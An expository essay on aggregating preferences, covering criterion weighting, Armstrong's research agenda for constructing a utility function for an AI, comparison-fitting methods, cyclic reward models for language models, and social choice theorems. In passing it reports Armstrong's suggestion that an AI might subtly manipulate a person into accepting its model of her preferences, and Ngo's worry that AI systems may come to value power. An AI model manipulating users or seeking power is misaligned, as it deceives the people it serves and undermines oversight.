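But anyone who uses sizes has to compare them across criteria. A common shortcut is to rescale each criterion so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then add the scores with equal weights. Suppose Pia is choosing a city for a winter weekend. City a has 10 museums and a temperature of 2°C, and city b has 6 museums and 5°C, so a = (10, 2) and b = (6, 5). With only these two cities, each scores 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, and they tie. Adding a third city can make either of them win:

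| Third city | Total for a | Total for b | Implied value of one museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.75°C |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1.6 | 0.3°C |
| (6, −25) | 1.9 | 1 | 7.5°C |

Pia would never choose either of the added cities, since a is better than both on at least one criterion and worse on none. They affect the result only by stretching the scales. Adding (0, 2) makes ten museums count as much as three degrees, while adding (6, −25) makes four museums count as much as thirty degrees. City a wins whenever four museums are worth more than three degrees, but whether Pia values them that way can't be determined from the list of cities.

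This method violates even a weakened form of independence. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) discusses this condition, under which two cases cannot produce opposite strict preferences on a pair if each person orders that pair the same way in both. Changing the third city from (0, 2) to (6, −25) reverses the strict preference between a and b, even though a still has more museums and b is still warmer.

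The problem comes from the rescaling rather than from weights as such. If Pia decides that a museum is worth one degree to her, a scores 12 and b scores 11 whatever else is on the list. Scales with fixed end points would also work, provided she sets the weights with those end points in mind. Weights still depend on the choice of units, as the remark about colour and price did, but strict priority does not, because changing the units doesn't change how any criterion ranks the options.

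The two rules can also be combined. Ben can discard jobs that pay less than $70,000, then apply weights to the rest. This is usually more sensible than strict priority throughout, since a person may have one or two minimum requirements and still be willing to make trade-offs once they are met.

### Rankings as categories

Some mathematicians treat a ranking as a category, the basic structure of category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Every object has an arrow to itself, and an arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C gives an arrow from A to C. If an arrow from A to B means that B is at least as good as A, these two requirements are reflexivity and transitivity. A preorder, which is a relation with both properties, is therefore a category with at most one arrow from any object to any other.

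Two of the rules are then standard constructions in category theory. Agreement gives the largest preorder contained in all the criteria, which is their product among the preorders on a fixed set of options. Union, with any arrows that transitivity requires added, gives the smallest preorder that contains all the criteria, which is their coproduct. Adding an arrow to a criterion never removes one from either result.

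Priority behaves differently because it depends on which arrows are missing. Suppose A is strictly better than B on the leading criterion and strictly worse on the next, so A ranks higher overall. If we add an arrow to the leading criterion that makes A and B tie, the next criterion decides and B ranks higher.

A weighted sum needs more than a preorder, since a preorder doesn't record how strong each preference is. *Categorial preferences and utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attaches a strength to each preference. If someone prefers cats to dogs with strength 1 and dogs to snakes with strength 3, she must prefer cats to snakes with strength 4. The post shows that a set of stated strengths can be extended to all pairs in this way exactly when the strengths around every closed loop add up to zero, counting a preference as negative when the loop runs against it. If chains of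 stated preferences connect all the options, this extension is unique. Otherwise, each separate group of options beyond the first leaves one strength to choose freely.

The strengths can be pairs of numbers in lexicographic order as well as ordinary numbers, so the framework can include strict priority. To derive a utility function, the post assumes that enough small strengths always add up to more than any large one, which excludes strict priority. The function is then unique apart from its zero point and unit.

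Strengths help when combining preferences, according to a reply to one commenter. The commenter had doubted that strengths matter, since a person will take the option she likes best however strongly she prefers it. If two criteria have strengths on the same scale, adding them pair by pair still gives a sum of zero around every loop, so the combined strengths also give a utility function. But the framework does not provide a common scale. Each criterion's unit is arbitrary, so Pia still has to decide how many degrees a museum is worth.

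The categorical treatment has therefore produced a consistency test, but no new way to choose between priority and weights. It also offers little help when someone's preferences fail the test. If the cat lover says she prefers cats to snakes with strength 5, no utility function fits her three statements. The post suggests looking for the most reasonable set of strengths near the stated ones, but gives no method for finding it.

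## Fitting one scale to partial and conflicting comparisons

No utility function matches all three of the cat lover's stated strengths of 1, 3 and 5, but some come closer than others. Least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting conflicting measurements, picks the utilities that minimize the sum of the squared errors. It puts cats 4/3 above dogs and dogs 10/3 above snakes, so cats are 14/3 above snakes. Each of her stated strengths is then off by 1/3.

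In 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a research programme that proposed much the same method for everything a person cares about. It would turn their scattered and conflicting preferences into one utility function that an AI system could act on. He gave the programme at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

### Collecting partial preferences

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. Each one compares two situations that differ in a single respect, within a mental model the person has at the time. For example, "I wish I was rich" implicitly compares being rich with being poor. Another example is not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person feels it.

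Armstrong looks for preferences in people's thinking because he and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone fits too many explanations to determine what people prefer. He accepts that this is a choice of definition, and that no fact requires anyone to make it.

At any moment a person is thinking about very little, so most of her partial preferences have to come from her answers to questions. But long questioning can create new preferences, so Armstrong allows only brief hypothetical questions that leave her in an ordinary state of mind. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as a world with conscious plants, because familiar concepts may no longer apply there.

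The answer to a short question can contain many preferences. When Notre-Dame burned in 2019, the fire threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Suppose ten firefighters could save it, with a 10% chance that all ten would die. Should they go in? Someone who replies that no object is worth a life has made a single comparison. In his own reply, Armstrong considered the relic's history, the millions who might enjoy it, the firefighters' youth and their acceptance of risk. He treats such an answer as many partial preferences joined by a chain of reasoning, and would record them separately.

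### Preferences about preferences

A person's partial preferences can concern the world, such as wanting someone to understand how black holes work, or her own identity, such as wanting to understand them herself. Armstrong thinks identity preferences may be more fragile, and he has considered combining them by a rule close to taking the lowest score. Scores of 10 and 0 have the same sum as scores of 5 and 5, but taking the lowest score ranks 5 and 5 higher, so success in one part of a person's identity cannot make up for losing another.

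People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. In Armstrong's scheme, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. Suppose Omar's fear of flying has a weight of 4 and his wish to visit his sister abroad has a weight of 3, so he stays at home. But he would also prefer not to be afraid, and if that preference halves the weight of the fear to 2, he flies. Other fears are harder to classify. For example, few people want amusement park rides either to terrify them or to feel perfectly safe.

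A preference about preferences does not automatically override the preferences it conflicts with. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Armstrong admits that how much influence to give each is one of several somewhat arbitrary choices.

He lets each of these preferences refer only to those below it in an order, because otherwise they can interfere with themselves. For example, "Simple preferences should count for less" is itself a simple preference, so it would reduce its own weight. He leaves out preferences that refer to themselves and regards them as an unsolved problem.

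People commonly reject values that others assign to them, so a person who is told "this is what you really prefer" will probably disagree. Armstrong suggests involving her in constructing the representation of her preferences. He adds that if the result seems safe, we might even want the AI system to manipulate her subtly towards accepting it. One reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and rebel more. A more basic problem is that the manipulation would change the preferences the method is meant to represent.

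### A utility function that someone has to build

Armstrong says he is constructing a person's utility function, not discovering it. The person's partial preferences contradict each other and leave many questions open, so several utility functions represent them about equally well. Some philosophers believe a single correct one exists, but he points out they have no effective method for finding it.

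For the same reason, he aims for an adequate result and distrusts elegant ones. A simple formula might be simple because it leaves out things the person cares about. He hopes that any reasonable way of making the arbitrary choices will avoid disaster, partly because the construction includes very general preferences. If poor extrapolation from someone's views on pain and autonomy began to support killing everyone, that person's strong preference against killing everyone would count against it.

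The resulting utility function depends on the person's character, including any selfishness or bigotry, but her false beliefs should not affect it. Suppose she wants to date someone because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. The construction records happiness and respect as what she wants, so a system acting on it would steer her away from the relationship if she was wrong about its effects.

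Armstrong wants a utility function despite these difficulties because he expects it to be stable. He thinks events tend to push agents that lack a utility function towards acquiring one, and that it is better to start with an adequate function than to drift into an arbitrary one. Thornley's and Petersen's arguments about incomplete preferences weaken this reason, since an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking everything. Armstrong's other reason is that a utility function is easier to transfer to new situations than other ways of describing goals.

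### Five comparisons

Armstrong planned to merge the preferences by grouping similar ones, extending them to all possible situations, putting them on a common scale and taking their weighted sum. Finding the common scale raises the same problem as Pia's museums and degrees. He expected most contradictions to turn into compromises. For example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games.

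He later found that adding scores can go wrong even in a small example. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, each with weight 1. Under the original method, every comparison adds half a point to the better option and takes half a point from the worse one. A wins two comparisons and gets 1. B wins three and loses one, so it also gets 1 and ties with A, although the only direct comparison between them favours A. If the person also preferred B to another option F, B would move ahead of A, because an option that appears in more comparisons has more chances to gain points.

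It also counts the same information twice. If the only comparisons are A over B and B over C, the gap between A and C is 1. Adding A over C, which those two already imply, increases the gap to 2.

Armstrong's replacement treats each comparison as a statement about distance. A comparison with weight w asks for a gap of w between the two utilities, and the method minimises

Σ w·(w − [u(better) − u(worse)])².

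Only differences matter, so we can set B to 0. D and E each appear in only one comparison, which a score of −1 satisfies exactly. The other three comparisons treat A and C symmetrically, so if A is a, C is −a. We then minimise 2(1 − a)² + (1 − 2a)², which gives a = 2/3.

| Option | Added scores | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

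A is now above B, and the gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 implied by the two-step chain and the 1 given by the direct comparison. A less welcome side effect is that C ends up above D, although the person never compared the two and C lost two comparisons while D lost only one. This happens because the direct comparison puts C only 1 below A, which raises C.

The weight w sets both how large the gap should be and how much it matters to get that gap right. Armstrong thinks the two usually go together in people, but using one number for both means that a weaker preference can produce a larger gap. If the preference for A over C has a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the fitted gap between them is 1.25. If its weight is only 0.1, the gap rises to about 1.68, because the comparison then barely affects the fit. An interviewer can avoid this by asking separately how much better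 A is and how sure the person feels.

### Options that no chain of comparisons connects

Least squares, like the cat lover's strengths, doesn't determine the gap between options that no chain of comparisons connects. Armstrong sets this gap by convention, giving every connected group the same average. Suppose someone says only that she prefers A to C and B to D, and has never compared E with anything. If the average is 0, then A and B get 1/2, C and D get −1/2, and E gets 0.

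The convention can give absurd results. If she says only that chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla and that flu is better than pneumonia, it ties chocolate ice cream with flu and puts flu above vanilla. Applied to Armstrong's comparisons of population size, which link only worlds of the same kind, it would make the average village as good as the average star-spanning civilisation. One comparison between two groups can replace the convention, so an interviewer should look for unconnected groups early.

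### How far to trust the scale

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) had already studied fits of this type, for data such as film ratings, in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. They treat options as points in a network and comparisons as flows along its links. Combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that analyses such flows, splits any set of comparisons into two parts. In the consistent part, every strength is a difference between two scores. In the cyclic part, each option's wins and losses cancel out. The least-squares utilities give the consistent part, and the remaining errors make up the cyclic part. The split for the five comparisons is as follows:

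| Comparison | Stated strength | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| B over D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B over E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cyclic part puts A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 1/3. The sums of squares of the two parts always add up to the sum of squares of the stated strengths, here 14/3 + 1/3 = 5, so the cyclic part makes up about 7% of the total. If the person had instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each with strength 1, the best-fitting utilities would all be equal and the cyclic part would make up 100% of the total. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this part a "certificate of reliability" for the scale.

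The cyclic part can be large even when nobody ranks options in a circle. The five comparisons contain no circle, but they leave a remainder because A cannot be 1 above B, B 1 above C, and A only 1 above C. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish intransitivity, which concerns the order, from inconsistency, which concerns the amounts. If an analyst records every answer as a strength of 1, some inconsistency is unavoidable. For n options in a transitive order, with every pair compared, the cyclic part is (n − 2)/(3n) of the total. That is 11% for three options, 22% for six, and close to a third when n is large.

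Some apparent inconsistency comes from how the analyst measures the strength of a preference. Suppose someone's choices follow the noisy rationality model with σ = 1, and three options have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. She picks the better of two neighbouring options 73% of the time, and the best over the worst 88% of the time. If the analyst measures strength by how far these figures exceed 50%, the two neighbouring preferences have strengths of 0.23 each, which sum to 0.46, but the preference for the best over the worst has a strength of only 0.38. Using the logarithm of the odds removes this discrepancy, because the strengths are then 1, 1 and 2. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) makes this point for comparisons of AI answers.

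The cyclic part can be local or global. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets comparing hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza with one another and with caviar, foie gras and truffles. The gourmets may disagree within each group, which creates local cycles among three similar foods, while nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The scale is then reliable between groups but not within them. Global cycles can arise only when some comparisons are missing. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D, the inconsistency appears only in the full cycle of four.

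They tested the method on six films rated by Netflix customers. Average ratings for the films had drifted over the years, so they compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. The cyclic part was 77% of the total when they used average differences in stars, 30% when they counted only which film each customer rated higher, and 115% when they used ratios of ratings. A least-squares fit cannot produce the last figure, because giving every film the same score would leave exactly 100%, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

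Splitting the comparisons into scores and a cyclic part identified two films whose order depended on how the scores were calculated. In the version with the smallest cyclic part, *October Sky* finished just ahead of *Witness*, but two triangles of comparisons that included both films had average cyclic flows 3.6 and 4.1 times as large as the gap between their scores. Other ways of calculating the scores put *Witness* first. *The Waterboy* came last in every version.

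### Where cycles come from

Cycles can come from mistakes, or from combining several criteria or several people's preferences. Jiang and colleagues argue that analysts should not assume mistakes are the cause. Suppose Pia ranks three cities, from best to worst, as a, b, c for museums, b, c, a for warmth and c, a, b for cost. If she prefers whichever city is better on more criteria, she prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The cyclic part makes up 100% of her comparisons, even though she made each one carefully.

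Now suppose Pia gives each city 2, 1 or 0 points on each criterion and adds them up. Every city gets 3 points, so all three tie and there is no cycle. Differences between total scores always fit on a single scale. Her cycle arose because she counted how many criteria favoured each city and ignored by how much. Adding points avoids the cycle only because she has decided that a point is worth the same on every criterion.

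The film data illustrates the third source. Each customer's star ratings put the films on one scale, so no customer's ratings are cyclic. If every customer had rated all six films in the same month, the average differences would have left no remainder. The 77% therefore comes from combining the ratings of customers who rated different pairs, and does not measure whether individual customers were consistent.

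An analyst with enough data can often tell why comparisons conflict. Careless slips tend to average out when the same person answers the same question repeatedly. A cycle that comes from using several criteria persists, but should disappear when the person compares the options on one criterion at a time. If a cycle disappears when the analyst examines each person separately, it came from combining people's answers. More data helps with slips, but a person whose criteria conflict has to decide how to weigh them.

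### Fitting a scale and cycles together

Developers of language models usually assume that a single reward for each answer explains people's choices between answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, instead fit a reward and a cyclic part at the same time. Their score for answer i against answer j is

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Here r is the reward, v is a list of numbers that describes an answer, and W is a fixed table of numbers chosen so that swapping i and j reverses the sign of the last term. The model predicts that people prefer i to j with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

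In the simplest case, v places each answer on a circle, and the last term is the sine of the angle from one answer to the other. Three equally good answers spaced evenly around the circle behave like rock, paper and scissors. Each scores 0.87 against the next, which gives it a 70% probability of beating it.

The earlier General Preference Model uses only the cyclic term. If answers are placed on a circle, each one beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. The members of a cycle have to be spread around the whole circle, so no answer can beat all of them. With more dimensions, the model can represent some cycles together with an answer that beats every member. But Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which it cannot do this. Adding a separate reward removes this difficulty. In the circle example, the cyclic term never exceeds 1, so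 an answer with a reward 2 higher than the rest beats each of them at least 73% of the time.

They checked this on artificial data with three answers that beat one another in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three. The models first learned to recognise the winner, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The combined model learned to recognise the winner faster than the rival and was more accurate at the end. Only the two-dimensional version of the rival failed to learn the cycle.

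The gains were small on people's actual comparisons. Huang and colleagues trained each type of model on a large set of preferences between answers and tested it on RewardBench 2, which mostly requires picking the best of four answers.

| Base model | Reward only | Best cyclic-only model | Best combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

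The combined model beat its strongest competitor by 1.23 points with the smaller base model and 0.85 with the larger. These gains are weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because a good enough scale could pick the best of four answers on every test question. Details of the design mattered about as much as the cyclic part. Removing a component that adjusts the strength of the cyclic part to each question lowered the smaller model's score by 1.14 points, while removing another component raised the score of one version of the larger model by 0.58. Huang and colleagues emphasise their result on questions with several equally correct answers, but the spacing of the reported scores suggests that the larger model led by a single question there.

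We also can't read the amount of cyclicity from the fitted model, because the ranking and cyclic parts separate cleanly only if the lists v average to zero. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), and the researchers acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some ordinary ranking information.

They also used the combined model to train a language model in several rounds. The first round relied entirely on the reward, and later rounds gradually introduced the cyclic part. With the smaller base model supplying the preferences, the trained model won 46.8% of comparisons on a set of hard questions, against 40.9% for a model trained with a reward alone. Other language models judged the comparisons. With the larger base model, introducing the cyclic part gradually did not always help. In one round, a model trained on both parts from the start scored higher on a conversation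 test.

Whether to model cycles depends on how large they are. Koriyama and Liang compare three ways of training on people's comparisons. The first uses a single reward. The second treats training as a game between two models, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The third repeatedly replaces an answer with another, favouring those that people prefer to the current one. Koriyama and Liang measure how far the comparisons are from a single scale by the largest error under the best-fitting scores. When this error is small, the first step of the second and third methods gives almost the same result as using a single reward, with each answer's average margin over the others as its reward. Later steps add nearly the same correction in both methods. An analyst who finds a small error can therefore keep the single reward and lose little.

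### Unfamiliar cases and the choice of model

Fitting a person's existing comparisons well does not show how to rank options she has never considered. Armstrong's programme needs such rankings because it extends partial preferences to all possible worlds. He initially wrote that standard machine learning should be able to do this.

Wei Dai, a writer on the philosophy of AI, disagreed. Dai values positive conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Ordinary comparisons cannot settle that question, however many there are. Dai thought people answer such questions by doing philosophy, so an AI system might have to learn to do philosophy first.

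Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to an earlier step, in which the system works out what the concepts in a person's mind refer to. He proposed doing this through the concepts that usually accompany them. For example, people who want "natural" products often assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply in a strange environment than "natural". He agreed, however, that machine learning could not yet solve Dai's problem. He also wondered whether partial preferences need to cover every case before being combined. Least squares does not require this, but it then leaves the new cases unranked.

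Dai also worried about building a utility function from whatever preferences about preferences people happen to have. Many people seem to have terrible ones, and if there are moral truths, the construction could make the wrong values permanent. Armstrong answered that he would defer to a moral theory with compelling reasons behind it, but did not expect to find one. For people whose preferences about preferences are bad, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. The outcome would then depend partly on the designer's judgement, which is consistent with Armstrong's view that someone has to construct the result.

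In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner (2019) questions the model of the person that the preferences come from. Values appear only in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A system trained only to predict people will tend to describe them in more physical detail, where nothing corresponds neatly to a value. In another discussion, Steiner warned that such a system might conclude that "Charlie wants to emit CO2". The system may therefore need a separate model of people that uses human concepts, even if that model predicts less accurately.

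A reader replied that a system with a more detailed description could still express human values in its own terms, much as travellers learn the values of people in other countries. Steiner answered with the example of health. Today, being healthy and having organs in a certain condition usually go together. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would not. Both descriptions fit the same everyday choices, but they imply different choices about becoming a cyborg.

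The reader suggested that the system could find all the reasonable ways of extending a person's preferences, construct cases where these differ, and ask her about those cases. This would help with cyborgs, since she can understand questions about them. Steiner doubts that it would work for the distant future, because people give unprincipled and contradictory answers about situations far from their experience. Their advice about how to reason could be even worse, and disastrous if a system followed it. Steiner also thinks that once someone has chosen a model of the person and a procedure for reading preferences from it, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong agrees, and gives this as a reason to say that we construct a utility function rather than learn one.

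### Values that absorb other values

Armstrong's utility function describes a person at one moment, but people reorganise their values over time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one way this happens, which he calls value systematisation. An agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler value that applies more widely. Ngo compares this to science, where a new theory explains many separate observations at once.

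Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Its followers start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. This principle gives definite answers where their old values gave none. For example, someone may believe that it is right to divert a runaway trolley by pulling a lever, wrong to stop it by pushing a person onto the track, and morally irrelevant whether one acts by lever or by hand. These beliefs conflict, and a simpler principle would settle which to give up. But it may also overrule convictions the person was sure of. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which means keeping the values one already has. Least squares is conservative in this sense because it keeps the scale as close as possible to all the comparisons, while utilitarianism gives up far more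 of the original values for simplicity.

Some readers doubted that the wish for simplicity is strong enough to override other values. A person whose rules conflict can follow whichever feels stronger at the time, or add an exception. Chess experts likewise add more and more exceptions to their general principles as they gain experience. One reader suggested instead that someone who likes Alice and Bob may find it convenient, when thinking about larger groups, to care about "people", and may later forget that this was a means of helping Alice and Bob. Ngo accepted that this happens but thought the need for well-defined values was the more important cause.

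People differ in how much they systematise. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people to judge strange but harmless acts and explain their judgements. University students justified theirs easily, but working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled when asked for a reason. Ngo adds that hardly anyone tries to systematise their taste in food.

Ngo worries that AI systems may do the same with the values they acquire in training. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world, which covers all three. Dai found it more plausible that such a system would seek power as a means, as political movements do. Ngo replied that training may reward these things directly, so the system could come to want them for their own sake. Conversely, a system that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if money is the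 only resource in its training.

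## Combining the preferences of several people

Putting one preference first and weighing preferences against each other are both harder to defend when the preferences belong to different people. Ana can settle a conflict between pay and usefulness by putting one first, or by deciding how much of one she would give up for the other. But if she and Ben disagree about a decision they share, always putting her first is unfair to him. And since neither of them experiences both lives, neither can simply decide how much of his satisfaction is worth a unit of hers.

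### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing a holiday together.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Coast | Mountains | City |
| Ben | Mountains | City | Coast |
| Carla | City | Coast | Mountains |

Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday. Two of them prefer the coast to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the coast. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. If the friends vote between two of the places and then between the winner and the third, the third place always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the holiday.

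In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem takes the four conditions that led to priority among criteria (generality, transitivity, unanimity and independence) and applies them to people's rankings. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) also requires the collective ranking to be complete and rules out a dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences always prevail. No rule meets all these conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of people.

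The holiday example contains the core of a proof. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking matches its members' preference whenever they agree. By unanimity, everyone together is decisive. Suppose that Ana and Ben are decisive as a pair. Both prefer the mountains to the city, so the collective ranking puts the mountains above the city. If it also puts the coast above the city, it matches Ana's preference against that of the other two. If it doesn't, the city is at least as good as the coast, so by transitivity the mountains are better than the coast, which matches Ben's preference against that of the other two. Either way, one person prevails over the other two on one pair of options. By the same argument that showed usefulness decides every conflict with pay, that person then decides every conflict. In a larger society, repeating this step shrinks the decisive group until one person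 is left.

The requirement that the rule handle every possible ranking is easier to give up than some of the other conditions. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, most rankings will never occur. Weakening transitivity helps less. Allan Gibbard studied rules for which only strict preferences have to be transitive, and found that all of them give power to a group of oligarchs. The oligarchs get their way when they agree, and each can veto a collective strict preference that goes against their own, much like the committees that represent incomplete preferences.

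Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the economist Amartya Sen concluded from the theorem that rankings contain too little information for satisfactory collective decisions. The three friends' rankings, for example, don't show whether Ben slightly prefers the city to the coast or dreads the coast.

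### Why the group's utility is a sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that ranks gambles as well as sure outcomes. Suppose that each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so do the group's. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi's theorem is that the group's utility W is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

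W(x) = c + w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

The weights are the same for every option. Some could be zero or negative, but all are positive if the group also prefers any option that someone prefers and nobody opposes.

A small example shows why the utilities have to add. Suppose Ana and Ben each get a utility of 0 or 1. The group's utility is 0 if both get 0, 2 if only Ana gets 1, and 3 if only Ben gets 1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, both get 1 on heads and both get 0 on tails. In the second, only Ana gets 1 on heads and only Ben gets 1 on tails. Each person's expected utility is 0.5 in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be indifferent too. The group's expected utility is 2.5 in the second toss, so it must also be 2.5 in the first. The group's utility when both get 1 must therefore be 5, the sum of 2 and 3.

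A group that combines utilities in another way can choose an option that all its members like less than an alternative. Suppose it multiplies Ana's and Ben's utilities in each outcome and maximises the average product. It would rather give each of them 5 for certain, a product of 25, than toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets 1, a product of 10 either way. Ana and Ben would both prefer the toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5.5.

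Harsanyi had already sketched another argument for the same formula in 1953. An impartial observer chooses between societies as if she had an equal chance of being each person in them, with that person's preferences. Her expected utility is then the average of everyone's utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, review the difficulties with this argument. It is unclear who is judging once the observer has given up her own preferences. It is also unclear whose attitude to risk to use when observers differ. John Rawls, who also wanted people to choose without knowing their place in society, rejected the use of probabilities and argued for making the worst-off position as good as possible.

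### Three objections to the sum

Harsanyi took his theorems to support utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximise total or average well-being. Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose Ana is cautious, and her utility for gambles is the square root of her well-being, while Ben's is his well-being divided by 10. One plan gives Ana a well-being of 100 and Ben 40, and another gives them 64 and 70. The first plan has the higher total well-being, 140 against 134, but the second has the higher equally weighted sum of utilities, 15 (8 + 7) against 14 (10 + 4).

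Nebel, commenting on an introduction to the theorem, describes a reply by the philosopher John Broome. When we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are already comparing their well-being, so we can read the comparison from the weighted sum. This is a reasonable interpretation of the weights, but someone still has to choose them. Multiplying Ana's utility function by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so the theorem cannot determine what her weight should be. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would settle the matter by convention, but with the same problem as in Pia's choice of cities, because adding an option that Ben would hate shrinks the utility differences between his other options and so reduces his influence.

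Peter Diamond's 1967 objection concerns fairness. Suppose Ana and Ben need the same medicine and there is only one dose. If their weights are equal and treatment is worth 1 to each, then giving the dose to Ana, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin for it all score 1. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance. A group that prefers the toss violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which implies that a gamble between two equally good results is as good as either.

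A defender of the sum can include the procedure in the outcome. "Ben goes without after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Ben goes without because nobody considered him", and Ben may mind the second more. This works, but it multiplies the options, as adding reasons to them does. It also leaves open what kind of equality matters. A plan could treat both patients on heads and neither on tails. Each patient would have the same chance as in the toss for a single dose, but neither would end up better off than the other. People who care about equal results prefer this plan to the single-dose toss, while people who care about equal chances see no difference. Mongin and Pivato report that these two ideas of equality conflict in general.

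The most damaging objection for practical purposes arises when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a lawsuit against each other. The winner will gain $10,000 and the loser will lose $20,000, including costs. Each is 90% sure of winning and so expects to gain 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = $7,000. If utility is measured in dollars, both want to go to court. But with equal weights, the group loses $10,000 whoever wins, so no probability of Ana winning would make the lawsuit worthwhile for the group.

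Mongin and Pivato describe three options for a group whose members assign different probabilities. The group can respect unanimous preferences before the uncertainty is resolved, respect them only among final outcomes and maximise expected utility with its own probabilities, or look for a compromise. If the members share probabilities, the group can respect unanimous preferences before the uncertainty is resolved and also maximise expected utility, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Overruling the two people in the lawsuit seems right, because they agree only as a result of incompatible beliefs, and at least one of them must be overconfident. Overruling a unanimous preference is harder to justify when nobody knows whose beliefs are better.

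### Bargaining with a product

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950, for people who will cooperate only if they reach an agreement. It maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without one:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of the two fallbacks. Suppose Ana and Ben must agree on one of three plans for a shared garden, and each gets a utility of 0 if they don't agree.

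| Plan | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's design | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Compromise | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Ben's design | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

Ana's design has the highest equally weighted sum, and the compromise has the highest product. If we double Ben's utilities, which describes the same preferences in a smaller unit, the sums become 12, 14 and 15, and Ben's design now has the highest sum. The products also double, so the compromise still has the highest product. We can therefore use the product rule without deciding how Ana's units of utility compare with Ben's.

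Nash's rule does require knowing each person's fallback. Suppose Ana could have a garden of her own worth 5 to her. Her gains are then 5 from her own design and 1 from the compromise, and she would refuse Ben's design. Multiplying her gains by Ben's gives 5 × 1 = 5 for her design and 1 × 4 = 4 for the compromise, so the rule picks her design. The sum doesn't depend on fallbacks, so it gives the same answer as before. Nash's rule is a plausible account of what two independent parties might agree to, but a fallback may reflect wealth or threats, which an impartial adviser would have little reason to reward.

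The product also favours Diamond's coin toss. If we apply it to expected utilities with fallbacks of 0, giving the dose to Ana or to Ben scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But if the coin lands in Ana's favour, giving her the dose still scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25, so the group would keep tossing and never treat anyone unless it took into account that Ben had already had his chance.

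### Voting on one proposal at a time

Groups often simplify a decision by splitting it into parts, which can produce the result that everyone likes least. In an exercise from the textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, three roommates vote separately on whether to buy a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. They like all three ideas, but each secretly believes they can't afford them all. If each ranks buying everything last and votes on each item according to his favourite combination, all three purchases can still pass.

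| Voter | Grill | Foosball table | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
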